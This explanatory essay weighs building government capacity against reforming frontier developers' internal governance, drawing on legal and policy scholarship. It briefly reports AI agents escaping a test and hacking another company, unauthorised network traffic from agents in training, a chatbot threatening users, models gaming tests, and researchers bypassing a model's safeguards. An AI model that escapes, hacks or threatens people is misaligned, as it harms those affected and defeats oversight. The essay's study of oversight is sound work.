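# Government Regulatory Capacity or Developer Governance Reform: Which Should Come First in AI Oversight?

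## What is the choice between government capacity and developer reform?

AI oversight is how a society checks and corrects the companies that build artificial intelligence. Two reforms could strengthen it. Governments could acquire the people, information and powers they need to supervise AI companies, or the companies could change how they make decisions and what they stand to gain or lose by acting safely. Many people want both, but both need scarce specialists, money and political attention, so somebody has to decide which to pursue first.

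Suppose a country can find twenty engineers who can test large AI models for dangerous abilities, and enough money to employ them for three years. The government could hire them for a testing body that would examine models from every company and advise ministers. Or they could design one company's internal controls, deciding who may approve a release and which test results must reach the board, and then check whether staff follow the rules. The testing body would cover the whole industry, but its engineers might see only what companies chose to show them. Engineers inside the company would see far more, but only at that company and only while its managers let them stay.

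The companies in question are mainly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples.

### The five parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is a government's ability to understand, check and correct what developers do. An editorial in risk&regulation, a London School of Economics magazine, defines it more generally as the availability of resources "to detect, assess and affect in meaningful ways". For AI, it helps to split those resources into expertise, information, money, legal authority and independence, because a government may gain one quickly and wait years for another.

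Expertise means having staff who can judge a developer's technical claims, but it is harder to say how deep their knowledge must go. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) borrows a distinction from the sociologists of science Collins and Evans between people who know enough to hold a credible conversation with developers and people who could build the systems themselves. The paper argues that AI governance now relies on the first kind of expertise, and that this starts to become inadequate once an AI system can game its tests or conceal its abilities.

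Information includes test results, incident reports and access to the models. Companies can provide it with little effort. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required roughly one email every few months from each of about five companies. But the rule had a legal basis that a new president could remove, and the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

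Money pays for salaries, computing power and secure premises. Legal authority is the power to demand information, order changes, block a release or impose penalties. Independence lets an agency reach findings that ministers or companies dislike. Researchers often measure independence from statutes. *The independence of regulatory authorities* describes how the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi scored the legal provisions that should protect agencies from elected politicians. But formal provisions are a limited guide to how well an agency performs, as risk&regulation's *Capacity in Regulation* points out. Distance from politicians also does not protect against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

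An agency can have some of these parts without the others. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, had more expertise in evaluating frontier models than any other part of the US government, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Five leading companies had agreed to let it test their models, but the agreements were voluntary and CAISI had no control over releases. Asia Society calls this mismatch an "expertise-authority gap" and finds the reverse in security agencies, which have strong powers but less practice in testing models. CAISI's independence also looked doubtful, since administration officials reportedly told it in June to pause publication of its evaluation reports. CAISI is an example of an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and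 advises on their risks, usually without power over developers.

A single score for capacity would hide this kind of gap. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) avoids part of the problem by grading an oversight body's resources and expertise separately from its independence and authority. But it still grades independence and authority together, so an agency with sweeping powers and little independence from its minister would be hard to place.

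### Developer governance, inside and outside the company

Developer governance means the rules, bodies and incentives inside and around an AI company that determine whether it acts safely. The internal part consists of the board, the ownership structure, the controls on staff and managers, and usually a safety framework. This framework is the developer's published policy on the risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes adding a team that examines the company's governance and risk controls and reports directly to the board. The paper proposes this because it finds little evidence that existing checks, which give some confidence in separate technical claims, extend to company-wide controls or to whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

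The other half lies outside the company, in liability, insurance and investors' demands. An insurer that must pay for a developer's accidents has reason to study the developer's controls and charge more when they are poor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines how far this would apply to frontier AI. It finds little sign that major developers are too poor to pay damages, a common reason liability fails. Proving causation is a bigger problem. When harm arises from interactions among many AI systems, courts would struggle to trace it to one developer, and an insurer has little reason to charge for liability that courts are unlikely to impose.

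Investors can put pressure on a company to bypass its internal rules. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that investors more often reward speed than account for danger. It cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A safety officer with the formal right to halt a training run would have to use it despite commitments of that size. It therefore matters to distinguish internal rules from outside incentives, because a company can adopt an excellent rule while every outside incentive pushes its managers to work around it.

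Different people can change the two halves of developer governance. A board can rewrite internal rules at its next meeting, whereas stricter liability needs a legislature or a court. Liability is still part of developer governance because the two reforms differ in who does the checking and correcting once they are in place. Public officials do it when the reform builds regulatory capacity, while managers, auditors, insurers or shareholders do it when the reform changes developer governance.

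Some arrangements mix the two. Under management-based regulation, the law requires a firm to plan and run its own risk controls and lets the regulator check the plan and its execution. Under delegated oversight, a regulator lets the firm, or people the firm employs, do part of the checking. In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the developer nor the government does the checking. Audits can begin with a voluntary commitment, a company's promise that no law enforces. In September 2026, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Whether such a promise would survive a serious disagreement depends partly on the backstop, a credible government power to step in when a firm's own controls fail.

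### Four possible orders

Under the *government first* order, public bodies build up staff, information and powers before anyone spends heavily on changing companies. Winter and Bullock, two legal scholars, come closest to defending this order. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now and prepare to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They would postpone restrictive regulation, but they don't argue against company reform. They already want reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers, which would change how developers work internally from the start.

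In the developers-first approach, companies change their own rules and outside powers follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a laboratory start by publishing who inside it can stop a model and who answers for each major decision. A contract then gives an outside supervisor the power to stop the model, and a law later makes the arrangement lasting. Their reason for this order is mostly practical, since one company can publish next week without anybody's agreement. They describe publication as a start and do not claim that it would be enough.

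Governments and companies could also reform at the same time, each doing the work it is placed to do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based international organisation, implies this approach by asking governments, businesses and researchers to connect their work on testing, verification and incident response. It does not specify what to drop if there is only enough money for half of that work.

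In a *triggered order*, progress in one reform, or the lack of it, sets off the other. A legislature might make audits compulsory once a government office has the staff to read them, or let an agency block releases if developers miss a deadline for naming who can halt a training run. The legal tool already exists in "if-then commitments", conditional rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. Winter and Bullock recommend them as a way to keep AI law flexible but do not discuss using them to sequence reforms. Someone has to verify that the event has occurred, so a triggered order needs a little capacity before it can start.

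### When the order matters

The order of the two reforms matters if they draw on the same resources, if one affects the other, or if either is hard to undo. Otherwise, people could begin with whichever was convenient and correct their mistakes later.

Government capacity and developer reform compete for resources, but only partly. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparing for transformative AI, since even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the cost. A government that accepted this argument would not have to choose between the two for lack of money. It would still need people, though, and Winter and Bullock warn that recruiting scarce experts takes years. Supervision requires many of them. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that financial sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's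 eye, proved extremely resource-intensive because the supervision was hands-on. AI sandboxes will also require expertise in safety, ethics and fundamental rights. But developer reform can draw on different experts. A lawyer who drafts liability rules could not replace an engineer who tests models, so hiring the lawyer need not take anything from a testing body.

Each reform can also affect whether the other succeeds. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, observes in *Import AI 456* that private verifiers, the outside organisations that might audit developers, would still depend on some technical competence within government. If so, money spent on auditors yields less until officials can tell a good audit from a bad one. Developer reform can also help government, since a company that records who approved a release, and over whose objections, gives a future regulator something to inspect.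 But one reform may also harm the other. Well-publicised company reforms could persuade legislators that the problem is under control, and a testing body without powers could lend credibility to models it was unable to stop. These possibilities need evidence, but each of them would make the order of reform matter.

The choice also depends on how hard each step is to reverse. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, as Winter and Bullock recall, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model of a leading system. Had the bill become law, changing that threshold would have required another bill. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, from the Washington think tank AEI, adds that improvised interventions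 set precedents and that delay in building institutions becomes more harmful as AI advances. These are reasons to start building government capacity early but to avoid writing detailed rules early. A developer, too, will probably find it harder to change its board's duties after it signs multi-year computing contracts or sells shares to the public.

### Who makes the choice

No single authority decides whether government capacity or developer reform comes first. Legislatures come closest, because they control public budgets and only they can create most kinds of legal authority. A safety institute cannot give itself new powers, but it can decide whether its testers spend their time on their own methods or on helping a developer repair its safeguards. Foundations and other funders act faster than legislatures but have far less money, so they may favor audit standards or training people who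 could later work for either government or developers. The main resource advocacy groups allocate is political attention. A campaign for a new agency uses meetings and goodwill that a campaign for stricter liability would also need.

Companies have fewer options. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that each company can slow only its own work, so a safety-minded executive could reasonably reform the company first and still want a government able to bind its rivals. Self-interest complicates every answer. Agencies tend to favor larger agencies, and a company that prefers internal reform may just want to keep control of its decisions.

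Location also affects the choice. Most frontier developers are in the United States, and Winter and Bullock expect Europe to be able to collect much less information about the most advanced models. This may be a reason to spend European money inside American companies, but Europe's own regulatory capacity may also give it influence abroad. Bach and Newman (2007), who studied a range of sectors well before the present AI industry existed, argued that market size alone could not explain Europe's influence over global market rules and that its domestic regulatory capacity helped to account for it. It could therefore be right for a European legislature to put government first and for an engineer employed in San Francisco to start with the company.

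### How to measure success

People who disagree about whether government capacity or developer reform should come first may be measuring different things. *Defining and Assessing Regulatory Excellence* (Coglianese, 2015) separates a regulator's characteristics, such as its knowledge and funding, from its actions and from outcomes. For AI oversight, it is useful to separate an agency's inputs, the behaviour of firms, and actual harm.

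Inputs are the easiest to count. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found relatively stable arrangements in 51 per cent of its assessments of institutions and organisation, and in 34 per cent of those of technical safety and evaluation. These figures show where governments have prepared, but not whether any developer acted differently as a result.

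Firms also have inputs, such as written policies, that are easy to mistake for behaviour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades what developers' policies contain. It gave one company 25 per cent for "tone from the top" because of a few statements in its policy, and nothing for oversight bodies other than the board, because the policy mentioned none. A company could raise both marks by editing its policy. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting the decisions that changed after someone challenged them, which is closer to measuring conduct. Changed conduct should reduce harm, but it also has some value in itself. Metzenbaum (2015), writing about environmental law, treats compliance both as a step towards fewer incidents and as an end in itself, because society values lawfulness.

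Harm is the measure that matters most, but it is the hardest to use. The worst accidents feared from AI would be rare, so a year without one proves little about either reform. If harm decreases, the cause may be a new law, a better-run company or luck. Coglianese notes that experts disagree even on whether a regulator should have to prove that it caused an improvement, and Malcolm Sparrow, a scholar of regulation, has written that agencies should not feel obliged to. An agency may not need that proof if it only wants to know whether a problem is shrinking, but a funder choosing between two reforms needs to know which would have prevented more harm for the same money.

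## Why build government capacity first?

It may take years to find out which reform prevents more harm. In their April 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock offer a way to act in the meantime. They base the case for preparing first on four assumptions about AI and government.

### Four assumptions and what follows from them

In their essay, Winter and Bullock assume there is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They do not try to prove that it will arrive, because they are writing for readers who already consider it possible. Someone who rules it out can reasonably stop reading.

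They also assume that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, how dangerous they will be or which rules would make them safer. Scholars of regulation use the term "pacing problem" for technology's tendency to change faster than law. AI may make this problem worse, partly because even developers may not know at first what a new model can do. People also underestimate exponential growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year.

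This uncertainty is their reason for avoiding detailed rules. In 1992 the United States passed a law on home taping, the Audio Home Recording Act, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. A similar mistake with AI could last a long time, because governments find it hard to change how they regulate once they have committed to one approach.

Winter and Bullock next assume that a technology with great military value will eventually need some government oversight. They think overregulation of nuclear power did serious harm, but point out that hardly anyone would let private buyers acquire nuclear weapons. If governments are going to intervene anyway, they should do so competently. Winter and Bullock also won't leave the work to companies, because a group of developers might write better safety standards than a government could but would be unable to force a reckless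 member to follow them. They add that attempts to solve the problem through clever corporate structures "have so far failed spectacularly", but give no examples.

Finally, they assume that institutions take years to build. A government has to recruit experts, arrange secure ways to test models and handle companies' secrets, and pass laws that give officials suitable powers. Pay alone can slow recruitment. According to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the conservative America First Policy Institute, the main federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earned more than $500,000. Experts who join the government might also have to sell shares in technology companies. But some recruitment may go faster than this suggests. The institute also reports that the US Tech Force, a federal scheme that places technical staff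 in agencies for one or two years, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, though it is unclear how many of those people could test a frontier model.

The reason to start with government is its long lead time. If two jobs must be ready by the same date, it makes sense to start the slower one earlier, and a company can rewrite an internal policy much faster than a country can build an agency. The other assumptions support preparation in general. So does the case for almost unlimited spending, which would apply equally to reforming developers and so doesn't help a funder choose between the two reforms. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend political capital just as freely, but every government has a limited supply.

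One could accept most of this without sharing their view of transformative AI. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, a 2026 paper, also concludes that governance cannot depend on a single forecast of AI progress through 2030.

### What each step would let a regulator do

Winter and Bullock would begin by collecting information. Transparency duties require companies to publish it, and reporting duties require them to send it to an agency. Publication lets academics and independent researchers look for problems that officials miss. Reporting can cover trade secrets and security arrangements that a company could not safely publish. A regulator that received these reports would learn how to read and protect them before an emergency. In the United States, Winter and Bullock would have companies report to the federal government, because states generally lack the means to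 handle such material securely.

Audits follow once the information duties are working. A private or government auditor would check whether a developer's safety policy is adequate and whether the developer follows it. The regulator could then verify claims it previously had to accept. Audits cost companies more than reports do, but Winter and Bullock expect the burden to stay small if the rules are well designed. They also note that some leading developers have asked for audit requirements.

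Whistleblower protection would give the regulator a source of information that managers don't control. This is particularly useful when a company does something dangerous but legal. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A developer could probably have legally released a similar model without warning, so a statute that protected only reports of lawbreaking might not have covered an employee who objected. American law already protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would similarly protect people who report substantial and specific dangers from AI.

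Information sharing would let a government combine what its agencies know. Officials need to agree in advance on who may see which secrets, because they would have little time to negotiate this in an emergency. The British and American testing bodies already run some pre-release model evaluations together, and the British body shares its results with the American one. Winter and Bullock also recommend that governments make clear that developers can exchange certain safety information without breaking competition law.

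Flexible definitions would help a regulator keep the law aimed at the right companies as the technology changes. The essay proposes letting an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. The EU's AI Act gives its regulator much of this freedom, but the statute focuses on models rather than the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has created a new one and taken on a full set of duties. But voters have less control over an agency than over a legislature, so Winter and Bullock would limit how much an agency may decide.

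Model evaluations would let officials examine a system for themselves, and a testing body gains practice with each one. The essay also proposes that governments subsidise independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research. Everything else depends on hiring, which Winter and Bullock consider the most important part of building capacity. They want governments to employ more skilled people than current duties require, and they suggest a reserve corps of private experts for officials to call on in an emergency.

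Several of these steps are duties on developers, so the position is not purely "government first." It combines light duties on companies with heavy spending on government now, and leaves restrictions on what companies may build or release until later.

Even light duties might change how a company behaves. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. If the law requires the document, managers have a reason to deal with the danger it describes. The effect would be stronger if courts could compare a developer's records with its competitors'. This prediction about incentives assumes that somebody reads the documents closely enough to notice when they are vague.

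### Regulating in a crisis

An unprepared government may do nothing for years and then do something crude. Winter and Bullock expect a better-informed government to need less heavy-handed measures, because officials who understand a problem can choose a narrower remedy.

Two months after their essay appeared, the US government provided a possible example. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. About a day later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch both models off for everyone, and public access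 to Fable 5 did not return until 30 June. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It remains unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's finding, or whether export law applies when a foreigner uses a model on American servers.

Rasser blames the lack of a trusted process for checking such claims and choosing a proportionate remedy. He wants Congress to create a security review agency with purpose-built emergency powers. But officials' lack of technical knowledge may not fully explain what happened. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on the use of its models, and Rasser accepts that an observer could suspect personal animosity. Better engineers would have helped officials who were unsure about the technical risk, but might not have stopped any who wanted to punish the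 company.

Legislators could make worse decisions after a more serious AI incident. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects that the typical legislator working on AI after a serious shock would know much less about it than those working on it today. An angry public might also welcome interference with AI companies for its own sake. He therefore wants people to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think. Drafting costs little because it needs only a few lawyers and no new agency. Governments have other preparation to do as well, since the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists emergency response, incident sharing and cross-border exercises among the areas where they lag behind.

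A crisis can also produce hardly any response. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped a test and hacked another company. By mid-September, Sanger and Volz could find almost no substantive reaction from the US government (*As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). When asked whether he worried that AI might cause human extinction, President Trump said he did not. More capacity would have given his administration better options, but the administration might not have used them.

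### Could preparation become a reason never to regulate?

Winter and Bullock want governments to hold off on regulating until it is clearly necessary. A company that dislikes regulation can always say that the need isn't clear yet. Casper and colleagues call this the "deny and delay" playbook and find it in past disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, industry promoted biased research and then argued that the science was too uncertain to justify action.

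People who favor building government capacity first think the evidence on AI is biased too. Developers choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Disasters are also rare, so the record looks good until one happens. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

But Casper and colleagues don't conclude that governments should restrict AI immediately. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems (such as a ban on certain uses), from process rules, which govern how they go about it (such as a duty to register a model or report an accident). Limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. It is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.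 Winter and Bullock recommend something close to this, so the two groups agree on much of what to do now.

Governments may still build a testing body and stop there. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against fifteen measures for gathering evidence, most of them duties on developers. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada each had a government AI institute but had enacted none of the other fourteen measures at national level. Some American states have since passed transparency laws, but the three national governments found it much easier to create an institute than to impose a duty on companies.

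Winter and Bullock would accept substantive rules if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing, but they set no date or level of danger at which governments must act. They admit that people may disagree about when the time has come. A reader commenting on Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, similarly wrote that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option. A legislature could make that decision easier by writing the trigger into law in advance.

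Companies could still lobby to weaken or delay the trigger. In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, MacCleery (2026) blames governments' weakness on decades of industry pressure rather than just on fast-moving technology and legislators' lack of expertise. She reports that more than 150 lobbyists apparently worked to gut Colorado's AI law. If she is right, a new agency will face the same pressure over its budget and powers, and its supporters will have to keep defending it after the vote to create it.

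### What about harm in the meantime?

People may be harmed while a government is still hiring, so the lead-time argument can also count against building capacity first. If institutions take three or four years to build and transformative AI is ten years away, there is enough time. But Wiblin cites growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. In that case, an agency that started recruiting today might not be ready in time. He supports more money for the federal testing body, but he also wants rules that slow developers down while their models are around human level, so that developers have time to check the models.

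Winter and Bullock can reply that some of their steps work quickly. A company can file a report long before the government has a full staff of engineers to study it, and a whistleblower needs only someone safe to tell. Courts can also make companies pay for harm under existing liability law, which Winter and Bullock want legislatures to improve as soon as possible.

They also doubt that strict rules would reduce harm overall, because authoritarian states would probably continue their research and advanced AI might itself help prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. This doubt reflects their belief that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They call this belief a rough heuristic, and someone who considers AI an exception has little reason to accept it.

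Winter and Bullock also argue on political grounds that people who want stricter regulation should support modest steps now and keep campaigning for more. A treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future, whereas California and New York have already passed transparency laws. Their advice is good for a movement that can run both campaigns, but if it can run only one, the modest steps may use up the attention that stricter rules would need.

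### Could a capable state be captured or misuse its power?

One objection is that an agency that understands AI companies may come to serve them. Rasser thinks this overlooks how badly the current system works. In June the government apparently acted on one company's unverified claim and shut down another's product, which he regards as regulatory capture already. He would judge a new agency by whether it could be better protected from private pressure than the current system is. That seems achievable, but it depends on safeguards that Congress would have to write and later presidents would have to respect.

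The risk that the government will misuse its powers is harder to answer. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their recommendations. They argue that in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government apparently used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company for taking a lawful position in a contract negotiation. They prefer steps that help a government protect people without giving it new ways to threaten them. For example, an agency that is very good at testing models would be hard to turn against citizens. They also suggest prohibiting officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

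Their main safeguard against an overzealous American regulator is supervision by Congress and the White House. But in the Anthropic dispute the apparent abuse came from the executive branch, and a president who approved of it would be a poor supervisor. Expertise is fairly safe to build under any administration, but legal authority is more dangerous because whoever holds office next will inherit it.

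Leicht also warns in *Locked Down* that a government that controlled the best AI systems and the supply of chips could use them to stop anyone else from catching up, which might make its control permanent. He expects governments to tighten their control of AI regardless of advice, so he would divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. This would make abuse harder, but each body would need its own experts, the staff governments find hardest to recruit.

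### Who else wants more government capacity?

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes much of the same programme. It calls for making CAISI a permanent institution with more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Congress would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. OpenAI also accepts duties on developers, including annual independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

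The proposal limits what this capacity could achieve. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for an evaluation, even for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Underfunding CAISI would therefore weaken the evaluation requirement even if Congress never repealed it. The proposal would also override state laws on the same frontier risks once the federal framework was in place. Winter and Bullock accept that sequence in principle, since they object mainly to removing state laws before a federal replacement exists. But if Congress counted the framework as in place before CAISI was ready, state duties could end before federal evaluations began.

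A company may sincerely want a regulator that is competent but has little authority. Bullock suggests that developers might prefer a government that could respond competently and in a targeted way if the public suddenly demanded regulation. OpenAI's plan would give developers some protection against crude intervention while leaving them the final decision on each release.

Support for more capacity also comes from outside the companies. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that CAISI has the right focus but needs more capacity. Federal News Network's October commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now.

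These supporters want the capacity for different purposes. The America First Policy Institute would give CAISI more money and a basis in law, partly so that officials could anticipate where AI is going and remove regulations that might slow it. It also wants experts who can help agencies buy and use AI. Such a programme could hire many of the engineers that Winter and Bullock want, but those engineers might spend most of their time on procurement and little on checking developers.

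## Why change developers first?

Developers already employ the engineers that governments are trying to recruit. People who want to change developers first think the fastest way to make AI safer is to change how these companies make decisions, because the companies have the knowledge, hold the models and can stop them.

Few authors argue outright for changing developers first. Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest, since they want a laboratory to publish who can stop a model, without waiting for a contract or law to require it. Most of the other support comes from legal scholars who explain why firms should manage their own risks under a regulator's supervision. They strengthen the case for reforming companies but don't claim that government can wait.

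### What developers have that governments lack

Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes how AI expertise moved into industry. In 2014, academic institutions released most machine learning models. By 2022, companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. In 2021, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent about the same on DeepMind alone. These figures are several years old, but the computing contracts companies have signed since make it unlikely that the balance has shifted back.

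Developers can also act quickly on what they know. A manager with the authority to halt a training run can do so within hours, whereas an official would need a legal power, an order and quite possibly a court to uphold it. Companies could rewrite their internal rules within months, before a new agency had finished hiring.

Developers also make many dangerous decisions before release, when outsiders see little. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By the time a government tests the finished model, staff have already chosen which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

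The attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 began at this earlier stage. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May, while the agents were still in internal training and testing, but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside regulator would probably never have seen that traffic. Still, the engineers' delay shows that access helps only if somebody has the time and the duty to investigate.

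Finally, a regulator needs working controls and records to inspect, and good ones let a small agency check far more. This point draws on a theory of regulation that scholars developed for factories and food plants.

### The theory of management-based regulation

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's work into planning, acting and producing results. A regulator can intervene at any of these stages. It can tell a factory which filter to install, or it can set a limit on pollution and let the factory decide how to meet it. Under management-based regulation, the regulator makes the firm study its own risks and plan how to control them.

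American food safety law works this way. A meat processor must list the hazards at every stage of production and find the points where it can control them. It sets a limit for each point, checks that production stays within the limit, and corrects the process when it doesn't. The processor chooses the limits, but inspectors can read the plan and the records.

Coglianese and Lazer think planning duties suit an industry when regulators can't cheaply measure the harm, can't prescribe one solution for everybody, and understand firms' operations much less well than the firms do. If pollution is easy to measure, a limit on it will usually work better. If all factories use the same stable technology, the regulator can require the best equipment.

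Frontier AI seems to fit because the worst accidents are rare and hard to measure in advance, and the technology changes quickly. Differences between firms matter less than in the food industry, because there are only a few frontier developers and they use broadly similar methods. The case therefore depends mostly on the speed of change and the many ways people can use one model.

Coglianese and Lazer model a firm that plans only if it expects to profit from planning, so the theory doesn't assume that firms want to be safe. Let C be the cost of planning and M the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. With no regulator, the firm will plan if its expected gain, E(M), is greater than C. Suppose planning has a 10 per cent chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to the firm, and otherwise reveals nothing useful. E(M) is then $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs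 less than that.

Now suppose a regulator will force the firm to carry out any safety measure it discovers, and there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public and costs the firm $2 million. E(M) falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not looking. Similarly, an AI developer that tests thoroughly may find a reason to delay its model, so a law that applied only after a developer found a danger would discourage thorough testing.

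The remedy is to penalise firms both for failing to plan and for failing to carry out their plans. Coglianese and Lazer expect most industries to need both penalties, but using both also requires the most from a regulator. Officials must recognise a poor plan and find out whether staff follow a good one. The theory therefore supports giving companies much of the work, but offers little reason to delay building the regulator.

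Food safety shows what can happen when the regulator falls behind. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its safety plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, mostly because the plants had not analysed their hazards fully. Yet Salmonella in the meat it sampled fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product. Weak plans may still have made food safer, though other causes could have contributed. The department also tested meat against fixed limits for Salmonella, and no comparable test exists for the worst dangers of AI.

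### Leashes for AI

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies the theory to AI. It compares fixed rules to roadside guardrails, which work only if engineers know where the road goes. A leash lets a dog explore, but someone has to hold it. Similarly, a developer could try new methods as long as its staff kept looking for dangers and correcting them.

Their example of a bad guardrail is a ban on using race as a variable in AI models. A model could still learn to discriminate by postcode, which often correlates with race. The ban could make discrimination worse if it stopped developers from checking how their models treated different groups. A leash would require developers to look for discrimination, fix what they found and check again.

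Coglianese and Crum also suggest that outside reviewers could improve a company's plan. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her, and the human operator was reportedly watching television on her phone. They think a regulator or auditor reviewing the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is speculation, but it illustrates how an outsider can contribute to a plan without writing all of it.

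Coglianese and Crum still see a place for some fixed rules. For example, a regulation could require a chatbot to offer information about a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves. They also recommend tighter leashes for systems that have already caused problems. At the strictest, regulators would approve a firm's plan and periodically review its operation. They warn that without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions" and write plans that nobody uses.

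### Why regulate the company instead of the model?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a planning duty should apply to the whole company, whereas many earlier proposals covered only models above a certain size. Their sample statute would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

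Supporters of spending thresholds prefer them to thresholds based on model size partly because size has become a poor guide to danger. California's SB 1047 set a training threshold of 10^26 operations alongside its cost threshold. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by working on them for longer. A smaller version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill even though it beat many frontier models at coding. Regulators would also have had to decide whether to count computation used in failed training runs or to produce artificial training data. A generalist official can follow a company's budget more easily, and a high spending threshold lets the government focus its few experts on the companies that matter most.

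Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent such failures. Two models can be more dangerous together, for example if a capable agent with no sensitive biological knowledge can consult a weaker model that has it. A regulator that only tested individual models could miss all of these dangers.

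Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A safe bank account can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail, whereas a packaged drug does not usually become more dangerous when its manufacturer's management deteriorates. An AI service used by hundreds of millions of people is more like the account, since its safety depends on the company continuing to monitor it and respond to attacks. The comparison fits less well when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because better management can then do little about the copies.

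Their argument is about whom to regulate, and acting on it would still require a legislature and an agency. But they also expect that, for the foreseeable future, the public will depend on large developers for knowledge of AI's risks, even under strong regulation. If that is right, poor governance inside those companies would weaken any regulator.

### How internal reforms change a decision

Suppose a manager plans to release a model on Monday, and on Friday a tester finds that one of its safeguards is easy to defeat. Each internal reform would have a different effect on what happens over the weekend.

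A board safety committee could take the decision away from the manager. Its members' bonuses and promotions should not depend on the launch, so that they have less reason to dismiss the tester's result. But the committee must hear about the result before Monday, and it needs the power to delay the release even if the chief executive objects. If it can only give advice, the manager may release the model anyway.

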